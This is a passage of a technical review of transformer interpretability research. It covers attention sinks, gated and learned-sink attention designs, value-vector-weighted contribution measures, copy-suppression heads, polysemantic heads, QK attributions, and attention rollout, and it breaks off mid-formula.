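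Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" in 2023 while trying to run models on endless text with a sliding-window cache. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* recounts that perplexity rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out of the cache, and that keeping four of them brought it back down. Those tokens held almost no content, but without them the heads had to divide the same total weight among the remaining tokens. In the example row, removing [BOS] multiplies every other weight by 2.5, so the head adds 2.5 times as much content to the residual stream.

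*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) examines how the first token attracts so much weight. A token's attention score depends partly on the length of its key vector and the angle between that key and the query. The first token's key is much closer to the direction of the queries than other keys are, which more than makes up for its shorter length. Suppose an ordinary key yields a score of 10 times the cosine of the angle, and the first token's key, at half the length, yields 5 times the cosine. With cosines of 0.1 and 0.9, the scores are 1 and 4.5, and softmax gives the first token 33 times the weight of an ordinary one. The first token's value vector is also short, so this large weight adds little to the head's output.

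A sink can form on the first token even if that token is not a marker, so an instruction that opens a prompt can have an inflated passage share. If the instruction's first word receives 0.60 of the attention as a sink and its other 49 tokens together receive 0.05, its passage share is 0.65, though hardly any of that depends on what the instruction asks for.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the attention sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting parts: a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's processing of the position vectors, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. But each part is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks, so no single mechanism explains all sinks.

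*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* tests the idle-head explanation in very small models by training the same network in two ways. When the network had to predict every token, it gave the first token 31.6 per cent of its attention. When it had to predict only the answer at the end, the share was 4.9 per cent, close to the 4.4 per cent that evenly spread attention would produce under the causal mask. Accuracy on the answer was nearly the same, at 32.0 and 33.3 per cent. A network trained to predict every token must produce an output at many positions where the earlier text doesn't help, so its heads have nothing useful to attend to there. Across three training runs with this objective, the first token's share ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 per cent, so chance strongly affects the size of the sink in models this small.

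Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks keep a model from mixing too much information between positions. Every attention layer does some mixing, and too much makes the vectors at different positions alike. A head that puts its weight on a sink mixes in very little. To test this, they replaced a single word in a text, such as "greatest" with "best", and tracked how the change spread through Gemma 7B. The replacement altered the vectors at other positions much more after they removed [BOS]. This shows that the trained model depends on its sink, but a model trained without one might limit mixing in another way.

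Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and their measurements support both predictions. They found strong sinks in 80 per cent of the heads of LLaMA 3.1 405B, counting a head if its average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. Their introduction also says that almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt falls on [BOS], but this is a share of attention rather than of heads. If four heads in five barely exceed 0.3 and the rest give the first token no weight, the token receives only about 24 per cent of the attention on average.

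### The metrics with and without [BOS]

Removing [BOS] from the example row leaves seven words with a combined weight of 0.40. Dividing each weight by 0.40 makes them sum to 1 again.

| | With [BOS] | Without [BOS], rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on "France" | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Maximum weight | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| Effective positions (Shannon) | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 2-Rényi entropy | 0.90 | 1.23 |
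| Top-2 share | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Mean distance in tokens | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Share on the last four tokens | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Every concentration measure falls and every entropy rises. The maximum weight falls only from 0.60 to 0.50, but it is now on "France" instead of the marker. The mean distance is 3.0 tokens, the same as even weights over the seven words would give.

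The effect on entropy follows a simple formula. If $s$ is the weight on the sink and $H_c$ is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling, the entropy of the full row is

$$H = -s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)+(1-s)\,H_c$$

For the example row, this is 0.67 + 0.40 × 1.59 = 1.31. As $s$ approaches 1, entropy approaches zero however the head distributes the rest of its weight. In a head with a strong sink, entropy therefore depends mostly on the size of the sink. Removing the sink can also lower entropy. A head that puts half its weight on [BOS] and half on "France" has an entropy of 0.69 nats with [BOS] included and zero without it.

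Rescaling can exaggerate very small weights. If a head puts 0.99 of its weight on [BOS] and 0.008 on "France", the rescaled weight on "France" is 0.80, so a nearly idle head looks focused on that word. Reporting the sink share $s$ beside the rescaled metric exposes such cases. When averaging over many rows, an analyst can also weight each row by $1-s$, so that rows with little weight on content contribute little to the average.

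In real models, the correction is large enough to reverse a comparison. Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculated average attention entropy in LLaMA models on web text, with and without the first token.

| Model | With first token | Without first token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1B | 1.40 | 2.42 |
| LLaMA-3B | 1.21 | 2.54 |
| LLaMA-8B | 1.21 | 2.61 |

The 8-billion-parameter model appears more focused than the smallest model when the metric includes the first token (3.4 effective positions) but more diffuse when the metric excludes it (13.6).

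Leaving out the first token does not always exclude every attention sink. Cunningham and Muça Cirone describe Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B as having several sinks. In their token-removal tests, they therefore protected every token whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of [BOS], treating these tokens as sinks. A rule based on fixed positions would also miss the relocated sinks in the GPT-2 experiments.

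### Whether sinks are passive

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that fits the passive account well. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to [BOS]. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the apostrophe's is the longest and that of [BOS] is the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

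Averaged over a whole model, the sink's attention weight also overstates its effect. In LLaMA-8B, the first token receives 0.708 of the attention but accounts for only 0.142 of the layers' output, by the contribution measure defined in the next section. Cunningham and Muça Cirone list the same figures for LLaMA-3B, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. Attention weight explained 8 per cent of the variance in the first token's contribution, while the length and direction of the token's value vector together explained 73 per cent. For other tokens, attention weight explained 45 per cent.

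The direction of the sink's value vector is the main evidence against the passive account. Across the layers of LLaMA-8B, the first token's value vector pointed slightly against those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, while the others had a cosine of about +0.2 with one another. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, found that the sink also pointed slightly against other tokens in five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families, with median cosines between −0.1 and −0.2. The sink's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as an ordinary token's.

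A short value vector can still be the largest term in the sum if its weight is large enough. Mudarisov and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of its value vector and recorded whether the sink, the current token or another position had the highest product. The sink was the most frequent of the three in about 51 per cent of Gemma-7B's heads and 60 per cent of LLaMA-3.2-1B's, but other positions were the most frequent in about 70 per cent of LLaMA-2-7B's heads.

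Cunningham and Muça Cirone then tested whether the sink's value vector matters to the output. They shrank it step by step to zero in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-8B, using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. If the sink only absorbed unused attention weight, shrinking the vector should have had little effect, because a sink with a zero value vector can absorb that weight just as well.

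They suggest that the sink cancels a drift caused by many small weights. Ordinary value vectors have a common component, so their contributions don't cancel out when averaged. The average of 1,000 vectors of length 1 would be only 0.03 long if they were unrelated, but 0.45 if every pair had a cosine of 0.2. Suppose a head spreads 0.1 of its weight evenly over these vectors and puts 0.9 on a sink vector of length 0.2, which has a cosine of −0.2 with each of them. The ordinary vectors then add 0.045 in their shared direction, and the sink subtracts 0.080, which more than cancels the drift. This agrees with the head that Cunningham and Muça Cirone plotted. Its shortest outputs were at right angles to the content direction or pointed slightly against it, and they moved towards it when the sink's value vector was set to zero.

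They also found that a head's output is shortest at a sink weight below 1, and they attribute this to the sink's opposing direction. This argument is weaker, because a sink at right angles to the words would also produce a minimum below 1. In the example with 1,000 words, the minimum is at a sink weight of 0.75 for the opposing sink and would be at 0.83 for one at right angles. The perplexity test doesn't prove the cancellation either, because the sink's value vector might supply a constant that later layers depend on. Rotating the vector to a right angle while keeping its length would help to distinguish these explanations.

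An analyst can leave out the sink and rescale the remaining weights to find out which words a head attended to, but must keep the sink to find out what the head computes. In the example row, rescaling multiplies the other words' contribution to the output by 2.5 and removes the sink's own vector.

### Gates and learned sink terms

Some newer designs let a head stay idle without a sink token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) separates methods that give the model an explicit substitute for the sink, such as a gate or a learned bias, from methods that try to remove the cause, for example by changing the softmax.

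Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, describe the gate that Alibaba's Qwen team tested. It multiplies the weighted sum of value vectors, $y_i$, by numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token's vector $x_i$:

$$y_i' = y_i \odot \sigma(W_\theta x_i)$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the gate's values in that range, and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention row looks like. The gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and in one layer from 83 to 4 per cent. In a model with 15 billion parameters, it also lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76.

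The share of attention left on the first token depends on where the gate is placed. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* quotes further results from the Qwen experiments, in which a gate shared by all heads left 30.1 per cent of the attention on the first token and a gate on the value vectors left 29.7 per cent. Neither gate lets an individual head switch off its whole output for a particular query.

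The gated model also did better on long texts, scoring 58.8 on the RULER benchmark at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 without the gate. Barbero and colleagues had argued that sinks are necessary for effective learning over long contexts. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the narrower claim that softmax models need sinks for tasks that require a response only to a trigger. The Qwen result suggests that models need some way to keep a head idle, and that a sink token is only one way to do it.

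OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models change the softmax itself. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes how each head adds a learned term to the denominator, written here as $e^{b}$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{e^{b}+\sum_{n=1}^{i}\exp(s_{in})}$$

*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the share belonging to $e^{b}$ and does not rescale the others, so the weights on the text sum to less than 1. Miller's 2023 proposal used a constant instead of the learned term. In both versions, unlike in ordinary softmax, adding the same number to every token's score changes the weights, because the extra term does not change with the scores.

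The learned term doesn't eliminate sinks on actual tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still finds them on [BOS] in gpt-oss, especially in the middle layers. It hypothesizes that the model needs [BOS] to supply a constant vector, which the learned term cannot do because it has no value vector. If so, this supports the view that sinks do more than absorb unused weight.

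### Comparing designs

Three heads can pass on the same content and still have different attention metrics. In the table, the first head is from the example row and has a value vector of zero for [BOS]. The second has no sink, but a gate multiplies its whole output by 0.40. The third has a learned term in the denominator that takes up 0.60 of the weight. In the second and third rows, the weights cover only the seven words.

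| | Sink on [BOS] | Gate of 0.40 | Learned term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on "France" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Weight on each other word | 0.033 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| Sum of the row | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Maximum weight | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Result of the entropy formula | 1.31 | 1.59 | 1.00 |
| Share of "France" in the output | 0.20 | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.20 |

The learned term produces the lowest entropy because the formula assumes that the weights sum to 1, and part of the row is missing. Rescaling the weights on the seven words to sum to 1 gives 1.59 nats in all three cases. A fair comparison would report this entropy together with the factor of 0.40. For gpt-oss, the analyst also has to remove any sink on [BOS], because both the learned term and that token can take weight from the words.

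Sink share fails in a similar way. It is 0.60 for the first head and zero for the other two, although all three contribute equally little. Sink share doesn't account for the gate, so a low value in a gated model doesn't mean that the heads are active. One number per head is enough to correct for a gate that scales the whole head. But the version with the lowest perplexity in the Qwen experiments has a separate gate value for every component of the output, which no single factor can represent.

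Some attention designs allow negative weights, for which Shannon entropy is undefined. The Differential Transformer multiplies one softmax row by a learned factor and subtracts it from another. If the two rows give [BOS] 0.60 and 0.80 and the factor is 0.8, the final weight on [BOS] is 0.60 − 0.8 × 0.80 = −0.04. Kobyzev and colleagues found that 41 per cent of this model's weights on [BOS] were negative. The figure was 50 per cent for Cog Attention, which gives each weight the sign of its score. Entropy can be calculated from the absolute values instead, but this treats subtracting a token's value vector the same as adding it.

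### Sink share in longer texts

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (September 2026) compares four small models, but measures sinks only up to 768 tokens. Two of the models are hybrids, and one of these also has "attention residuals", which let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers.

| Model | Sink share at 96 tokens | Sink share at 768 tokens | Entropy at 96 tokens | Entropy at 768 tokens | Softmax layers |
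|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.6% | 12.6% | 1.63 | 3.76 | 8 |
| Gated | 26.1% | 10.3% | 1.40 | 3.39 | 8 |
| Hybrid | 18.3% | 7.5% | 2.25 | 4.26 | 2 |
| Hybrid with attention residuals | 20.2% | 4.6% | 2.48 | 4.38 | 2 |

All four sink shares fall with length, but the standard model's share grows relative to what the first token would get under even attention, as shown in the previous section. The gated model has both a lower sink share and lower entropy than the standard model, so a weaker sink doesn't necessarily make a row more diffuse.

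The designs can't be ranked reliably, because the standard model's sink share varied more between training runs than sink share differed between designs. The gate stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the Qwen experiments. The small model had therefore not learned to use the gate to suppress its heads' output, so its result is weak evidence about gates in large models.

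The hybrids' averages cover two layers instead of eight because their linear layers have no attention rows. The same problem will affect the test the paper plans for Kimi K3, which has 93 layers, 24 of them softmax. If the first token received 40 per cent of the attention in each softmax layer, the sink share would be 40 per cent averaged over those layers, but about 10 per cent if the linear layers were counted as zero. The planned test will average only the softmax layers and also report each layer separately. The sink will count as fixed if the average stays below 5 per cent at every length up to a million tokens, and as not fixed if it exceeds 20 per cent at any of those lengths.

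## What an attended token contributes

An attention sink can take most of a head's weight and add little to its output. If ordinary words can do the same, a common inference is in trouble: the step from "the head gave 'France' a high weight" to "the answer relied on 'France'". That step needs three premises:

1. A high weight on a position means that the position contributes much to the head's output.
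2. The position still stands for the word written there.
3. What enters the head's output affects the answer.

The first premise is the easiest to check because the weights, value vectors and outputs all belong to a single attention layer, so an analyst can compute the contributions exactly.

### Norm-weighted attention

A head's output stays the same if the output matrix $W_O$ multiplies each value vector before the head adds them up instead of afterwards:

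$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} f_j, \qquad f_j = W_O v_j$$

The projected value vector $f_j$ is what the head would add to the residual stream if it put all its weight on position $j$. With weight $\alpha_{ij}$, the head adds $\alpha_{ij} f_j$, which has length $\alpha_{ij}\lVert f_j \rVert$. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed this length as the measure of how much a head takes from a position. Anyone who compares raw weights instead assumes that all the projected vectors are equally long.

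In the worked row at "city", suppose the [BOS] vector is one twentieth as long as the others. Multiplying each attention weight by the relative length of its vector gives 0.03 for [BOS], 0.20 for "France" and 0.033 for each of the six other words, a total of 0.43. The share of [BOS] falls from 60 to 7 per cent, and the share of "France" rises from 20 to 47 per cent. "France" still has six times the share of "capital" because their vectors are equally long.

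In practice, the lengths vary with the token. Kobayashi and colleagues measured them in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, they typically varied by about 22 per cent around the average, although in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. For BERT's separator token, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely canceled out. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This cancellation helps explain why Clark and colleagues could change the weights on the separator with little effect on BERT's predictions.

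Common words also tended to have short vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of words such as "the" mostly through their value vectors, and a plot of the attention weights cannot show this.

Translation allows the two measures to be checked against human judgment, because people can mark which source word corresponds to which translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English model and matched each English word to the German word with the highest weight, or to the one with the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with vector lengths. These rates come from matching each attention row to the English word the model had just taken in. When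 they matched it to the word the model was about to produce, the error rates rose to 47.7 and 41.4 per cent. Vector length reduced errors both times, but assigning the row to the wrong word increased them more than ignoring the vectors did.

### Contribution weights

Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and a measure based on length alone counts both as large contributions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone correct for this by measuring how far each weighted vector extends in the direction of the output:

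$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (\alpha_{ij} f_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert f_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos(o_i, f_j)$$

A position's contribution weight is its attention weight times the length of its vector relative to the output $o_i$, times the cosine of the angle between the two. The contributions add up to 1 because the weighted vectors add up to $o_i$. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative or exceed 1. If a head puts 0.7 of its weight on one vector and 0.3 on an equally long vector pointing the opposite way, the output is 0.4 times as long as either vector, and the contributions are 1.75 and −0.75.

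The last two columns of the table show the effect of direction in the example row. Both keep the same weights and lengths, but in one the vectors of the six minor words all point the same way, and in the other they are at right angles to one another. In both columns, the vectors of "France" and [BOS] are at right angles to all the other vectors. Percentages are rounded.

| | Attention weight | Share by length | Contribution, six words agree | Contribution, six words unrelated |
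|---|---|---|---|---|
| [BOS] | 60% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
| "France" | 20% | 47% | 49% | 84% |
| Six other words together | 20% | 47% | 49% | 14% |

If the six small vectors point in the same direction, their sum has a length of 0.20, the same as the vector from "France" alone. If they are at right angles to one another, their sum has a length of only 0.08, and "France" dominates the output.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well the separate factors predict contributions in LLaMA-3.1-8B. They took the combined output of all heads in a layer as $o_i$, so a position's contribution also depends on whether the other heads' outputs point in the same direction. The table shows how much of the variance in contribution each predictor explained on web text.

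| Predictor | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5.5% | 44.9% |
| Weight × relative length | 48.9% | 57.9% |
| Weight × cosine | 30.5% | 83.4% |

Over all tokens, attention weight explains almost none of the variance, and adding vector length helps most because the sink has an unusually short vector. When the sink is excluded, direction matters more than length. Weight alone still explains less than half of the variance, so the first premise also fails for ordinary words, though much less badly than for the sink. On mathematics problems, the figures for weight alone were nearly the same, at 6.0 per cent over all tokens and 45.5 per cent without the sink. The product of all three factors would explain 100 per cent by definition, so this analysis shows how contributions arise within a layer, but not that they predict the model's answers.

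Replacing weights with contributions also changes the concentration metrics. Cunningham and Muça Cirone took the absolute values of the contributions, rescaled them to sum to 1 and computed their entropy. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average entropy was 1.79 nats (6.0 effective positions), compared with 1.21 for attention. Without the first token, it was 2.27 nats (9.7 positions), compared with 2.61 for attention. Attention weights make this model look more selective than contributions do when the first token is included, and less selective when it is left out.

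### Removing what the heads copy

Cunningham and Muça Cirone provide stronger evidence with the removal tests mentioned earlier, which they ran on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B with sequences of up to 512 tokens. They compared four measures: raw attention weight, weight times vector length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute contribution weight. If a measure is good, removing the value vectors of the tokens it ranks highest in each layer should raise perplexity a lot, and removing those of the tokens it ranks lowest should raise it only a little.

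Raw attention did worst and contribution weights did best, and including direction gave the largest improvement. The order was the same on mathematics problems and mostly the same on web text. LLaMA-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU through more removals when tokens were dropped according to contribution weights. Ranking tokens across the whole network instead of within each layer made the results less stable and reduced the advantage of contribution weights.

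Protecting the sinks from removal affects the comparison. Without that protection, raw attention ranked the sinks highest, and removing them made the models collapse at once. Cunningham and Muça Cirone treat this as a fault of raw attention, but the test favors measures whose top-ranked tokens cause more damage when removed. By that rule, raw attention had found positions that the models badly needed. Qwen3-8B also deteriorated early when the experiment removed tokens ranked as unimportant, because most of the measures had included some of its several sinks among them.

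A position can contribute little to a layer's output and still be necessary for the model's predictions. Contribution weights are a better guide than attention weights to what a layer computes from ordinary words, but they don't measure a position's effect on the answer.

### A head that makes its target less likely

Even when an attended token has a large effect on the answer, that effect can be the opposite of what a reader would expect from the attention row. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyzes head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, counting from zero. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favor "love" as the next word because it has already occurred. The head then attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the correct word "war" more likely.

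To find the sign of such an effect, an analyst has to compare the head's output with the directions that the unembedding matrix assigns to words. If $u_t$ is the direction for token $t$, position $j$ directly changes that token's score by about

$$u_t \cdot (\alpha_{ij} f_j)$$

leaving aside the final normalization. In an invented case, the head puts 0.8 of its weight on "love", and the projected vector has a product of −3 with the direction for "love" and 0 with the direction for "war". The score of "love" falls by 2.4. If the two scores were 5 and 4 before, they are now 2.6 and 4, and in a choice between the two words the probability of "love" drops from 0.73 to 0.20.

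Contribution weights don't reveal this reversal. "Love" supplies nearly all of the head's output, so its contribution weight is close to 1, even though that output opposes the word. The weight would be negative only if the word's position opposed the output of the head or layer.

McDougall and colleagues checked the mechanism in the head's matrices and on web text. In the matrices, for 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, a token that receives all the head's attention is among the ten tokens whose scores fall most. In web text, this happened in 78.2 per cent of the cases with an attention weight above 0.10, and many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The weight on "love" is high because the model is about to predict "love". In the matrices, for 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, a query that encodes the prediction of a word matches that word's key better than any other.

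They then reduced the head to this mechanism alone, keeping only the downward push on words that the earlier layers were already predicting strongly. The reduced head preserved 76.9 per cent of the original's effect on the next-token distribution, but only 45 per cent when measured by the absolute change in prediction error. Copy suppression is therefore the head's main role, though much of its behavior remains unexplained.

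The head also raises output entropy, whereas most heads lower it. Removing its direct effect turned GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to underconfident on the calibration measure that McDougall and colleagues used. The head helped on average, but on individual tokens it did harm almost as often as good. A sharply focused attention row in this head therefore often means that the model is becoming less sure of the word in focus.

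Copy suppression also complicates experiments that remove heads. When GPT-2 Small has to name one of two people in a sentence, certain heads copy the right name to the output, and suppression heads partly counteract them. After McDougall and colleagues removed the copying heads, the suppression heads had less to suppress. This accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads, so the drop in performance understated the copying heads' contribution. The researchers found weaker signs of copy suppression in models from the Pythia family. They also found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium, but didn't work out the mechanism there.

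### One pattern, several functions

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* gives a reason to be cautious about labeling a head by what it does on one kind of text and then using that label to interpret its weights in every other text.

The 2024 paper uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few "features", which are directions that often have a recognizable meaning. For each head in GPT-2 Small, it examines the ten features that the head contributed to most. All ten were closely related in only about a tenth of the heads, which suggests that the rest are polysemantic, meaning that they perform at least two tasks.

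The autoencoder can learn misleading features, so the paper checked one head without it. It built a dataset for each of two tasks attributed to head 2 in layer 10, then removed each head in that layer in turn. On both datasets, removing head 2 raised the prediction error more than removing any other head. This confirms two roles for head 2, but the 90 per cent is still an estimate from the features.

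*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool for inspecting attention heads across many texts, and gives a clear example of a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three behaviors. Earlier work had found that this early-layer head helps compute the width of a line by attending from one line break to a previous one. On a wider range of text, it also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the first, as from "776" to "1". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviors. A reader who sees only a weight of 0.9 on an earlier token therefore can't tell whether the head is processing a word, a date or a line width.

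Even a correct label can be incomplete. Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had revealed that limit.

Conversely, attention patterns that look different may serve the same function. Another head in the same model was first noticed because it picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it attends to speakers in a dialogue and to other items the model is about to mention again. Luger and colleagues think it does one general job, copying whatever earlier layers have marked as relevant, but they examined only a handful of examples and say they aren't fully convinced.

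A function may also be spread over several heads so that no single head shows it clearly, a possibility known as attention superposition. For example, suppose two heads each put 0.6 of their weight on "is" and 0.4 on "France". If their projected vectors for "is" are equal and opposite, and their vectors for "France" are identical, the "is" terms cancel in the layer's output and only the contribution from "France" remains. Contribution weights computed for the whole layer would show this, but reading each head's attention row separately would not.

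The evidence that real models work this way is mixed. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacements that use 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer, with each feature carried by its own combination of heads. When they tied each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. They presented this as preliminary but significant evidence of superposition. However, a combination of heads also gives each feature more freedom to fit the data, so some improvement is likely even without superposition.

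Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they still had no confirmed example in a real language model. They set a demanding standard, requiring a behavior that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) splits a model's parameters into simpler components and finds that those in attention layers usually span several heads. One behavior it traces across heads is attention to the previous token. This is further evidence that a head is often the wrong unit of analysis, but a computation that spans several heads can still be readable in each of them, so it does not necessarily meet Luger and colleagues' standard.

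### Why a head attended where it did

Contribution weights start from a given attention row and measure what follows from it. A further question is why the row has its high weights where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, answer it with "QK attributions", named after the query and the key. The method writes the vectors at both positions as sums of features, $x_i = \sum_m a_m g_m$ and $x_j = \sum_n b_n h_n$, where $a_m$ and $b_n$ are the strengths of the features. Since the query and the key are linear in these vectors, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

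$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n \,(W_Q g_m)\cdot(W_K h_n)$$

In practice, the score also includes terms for a constant and for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. In the example row, "France" has a score of 1.79. An invented breakdown might be +1.60 from a query feature for "place name expected" paired with a key feature for "country", +0.50 from other matching pairs, and −0.31 from pairs that don't match.

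Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier analysis had shown only that the model copied the name from the first "Sally". QK attributions showed that the relevant heads respond to names, and specifically to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" in a selected 3 to 10 per cent of heads. The model then predicted generic aunts' names instead of "Sally".

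In a second test, the model completed a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). Suppressing the "opposite" features in the queries of the relevant heads made the model favor synonyms of "petit" instead. In both tests, changing what the heads matched changed the answer, which is much better evidence than a high attention weight on "Sally" or "petit" would be.

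The method explains scores, but a weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. "France" has a weight of 0.20 in the example row partly because [BOS] has a score of 2.89. If that score were 0, the weight on "France" would be 0.46, even though its QK attributions would be the same. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a high weight may require explaining why the head didn't attend elsewhere, and their method doesn't yet find the important competing positions automatically.

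QK attributions can also explain weights that make no sense from the words alone. Luger and colleagues studied a head that tends to attend to places that don't belong together. They used 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the country's name drew the head's attention to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" when it processed "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast".

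The largest term in the score paired a feature for Ivory Coast with a feature for Zambia, which was active at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and had written the Zambia feature at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The head was responding to information about Zambia stored at "a" rather than to the word itself, so the second premise fails here.

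## Whether attention shows what the answer depends on

What happened in the Zambia example can happen at any position. Attention heads and feed-forward layers add information to every position, so beyond the first layer, an attention weight on a position can reflect more than the word there. An analyst who traces the weight back to the right word still has to find out whether the answer would change without that word.

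### What a position holds after several layers

As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, an attention head reads from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, including whatever earlier layers have added to them.

Punctuation is a likely place for such additions, because a comma has little content and comes after the clause it closes. Suppose a model processes the review "The soup was cold, so we left". At the comma, an early head puts most of its weight on "cold" and writes a summary of the clause, roughly "complaint about food". At "so", a later head puts 0.85 of its weight on the comma and 0.05 on "cold". Replacing "cold" with "delicious" would change what the later head copies from the comma, while replacing the comma with a dash might change very little, even though the later head's weights would suggest that it responds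 to punctuation.

A researcher can test for such a summary by running the model on the version with "delicious", saving the vector at the comma, and inserting it at the same place in the run with "cold". If the model then predicts a happier continuation, the prediction depends on the information stored at the comma.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens by calculating how strongly each vector inside the model responds to a small change in each input token. Dividing each response by the sum over all tokens gives each token a share between 0 and 1 (*Telling BERT's full story*, 2020). The share from the token at the vector's own position fell with every layer, although that token usually remained the largest single contributor. Most of the rest came from nearby tokens.

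The largest single contributor to a vector may supply only a small share of it. The test sentences averaged 58 tokens. In a sentence of that length, if a token supplies 15 per cent of the vector at its own position, the other 57 supply an average of only 1.5 per cent each, but 85 per cent in total.

Brunner and colleagues also tried to recover the original word from the vector. They trained a function to map each vector back to an input embedding, then checked whether the nearest embedding in the sentence belonged to the original word. Tokens remained largely identifiable, though less so in later layers. The two results are compatible because a vector can identify its own word and also carry information from another word, such as a country or a complaint.

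BERT may be a favorable case, because it is trained to fill in hidden words, which rewards keeping track of which word belongs where. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) cites measurements in which transformers lost information about the input word with depth, though models trained like BERT regained some of it in the uppermost layers. In a model that predicts the next token, the last-layer vector at "city" must encode the next word, "of", and the training objective doesn't require it to preserve "city".

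Because of this mixing, each layer's weight on a position applies to a different mixture. This undermines the common shortcut of adding up the weights on one position over all layers and calling the sum "attention to France".

### Attention rollout

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) proposes a correction called attention rollout, which follows the weights back through the layers to the input. For each layer $l$, it takes the matrix of attention weights $A^{(l)}$, usually averaged over heads, and adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent what each position keeps of its own vector. It then rescales the rows to sum to 1 and multiplies the matrices of all $L$ layers:

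$$\tilde A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \tilde A^{(L)} \cdots \tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)}$$

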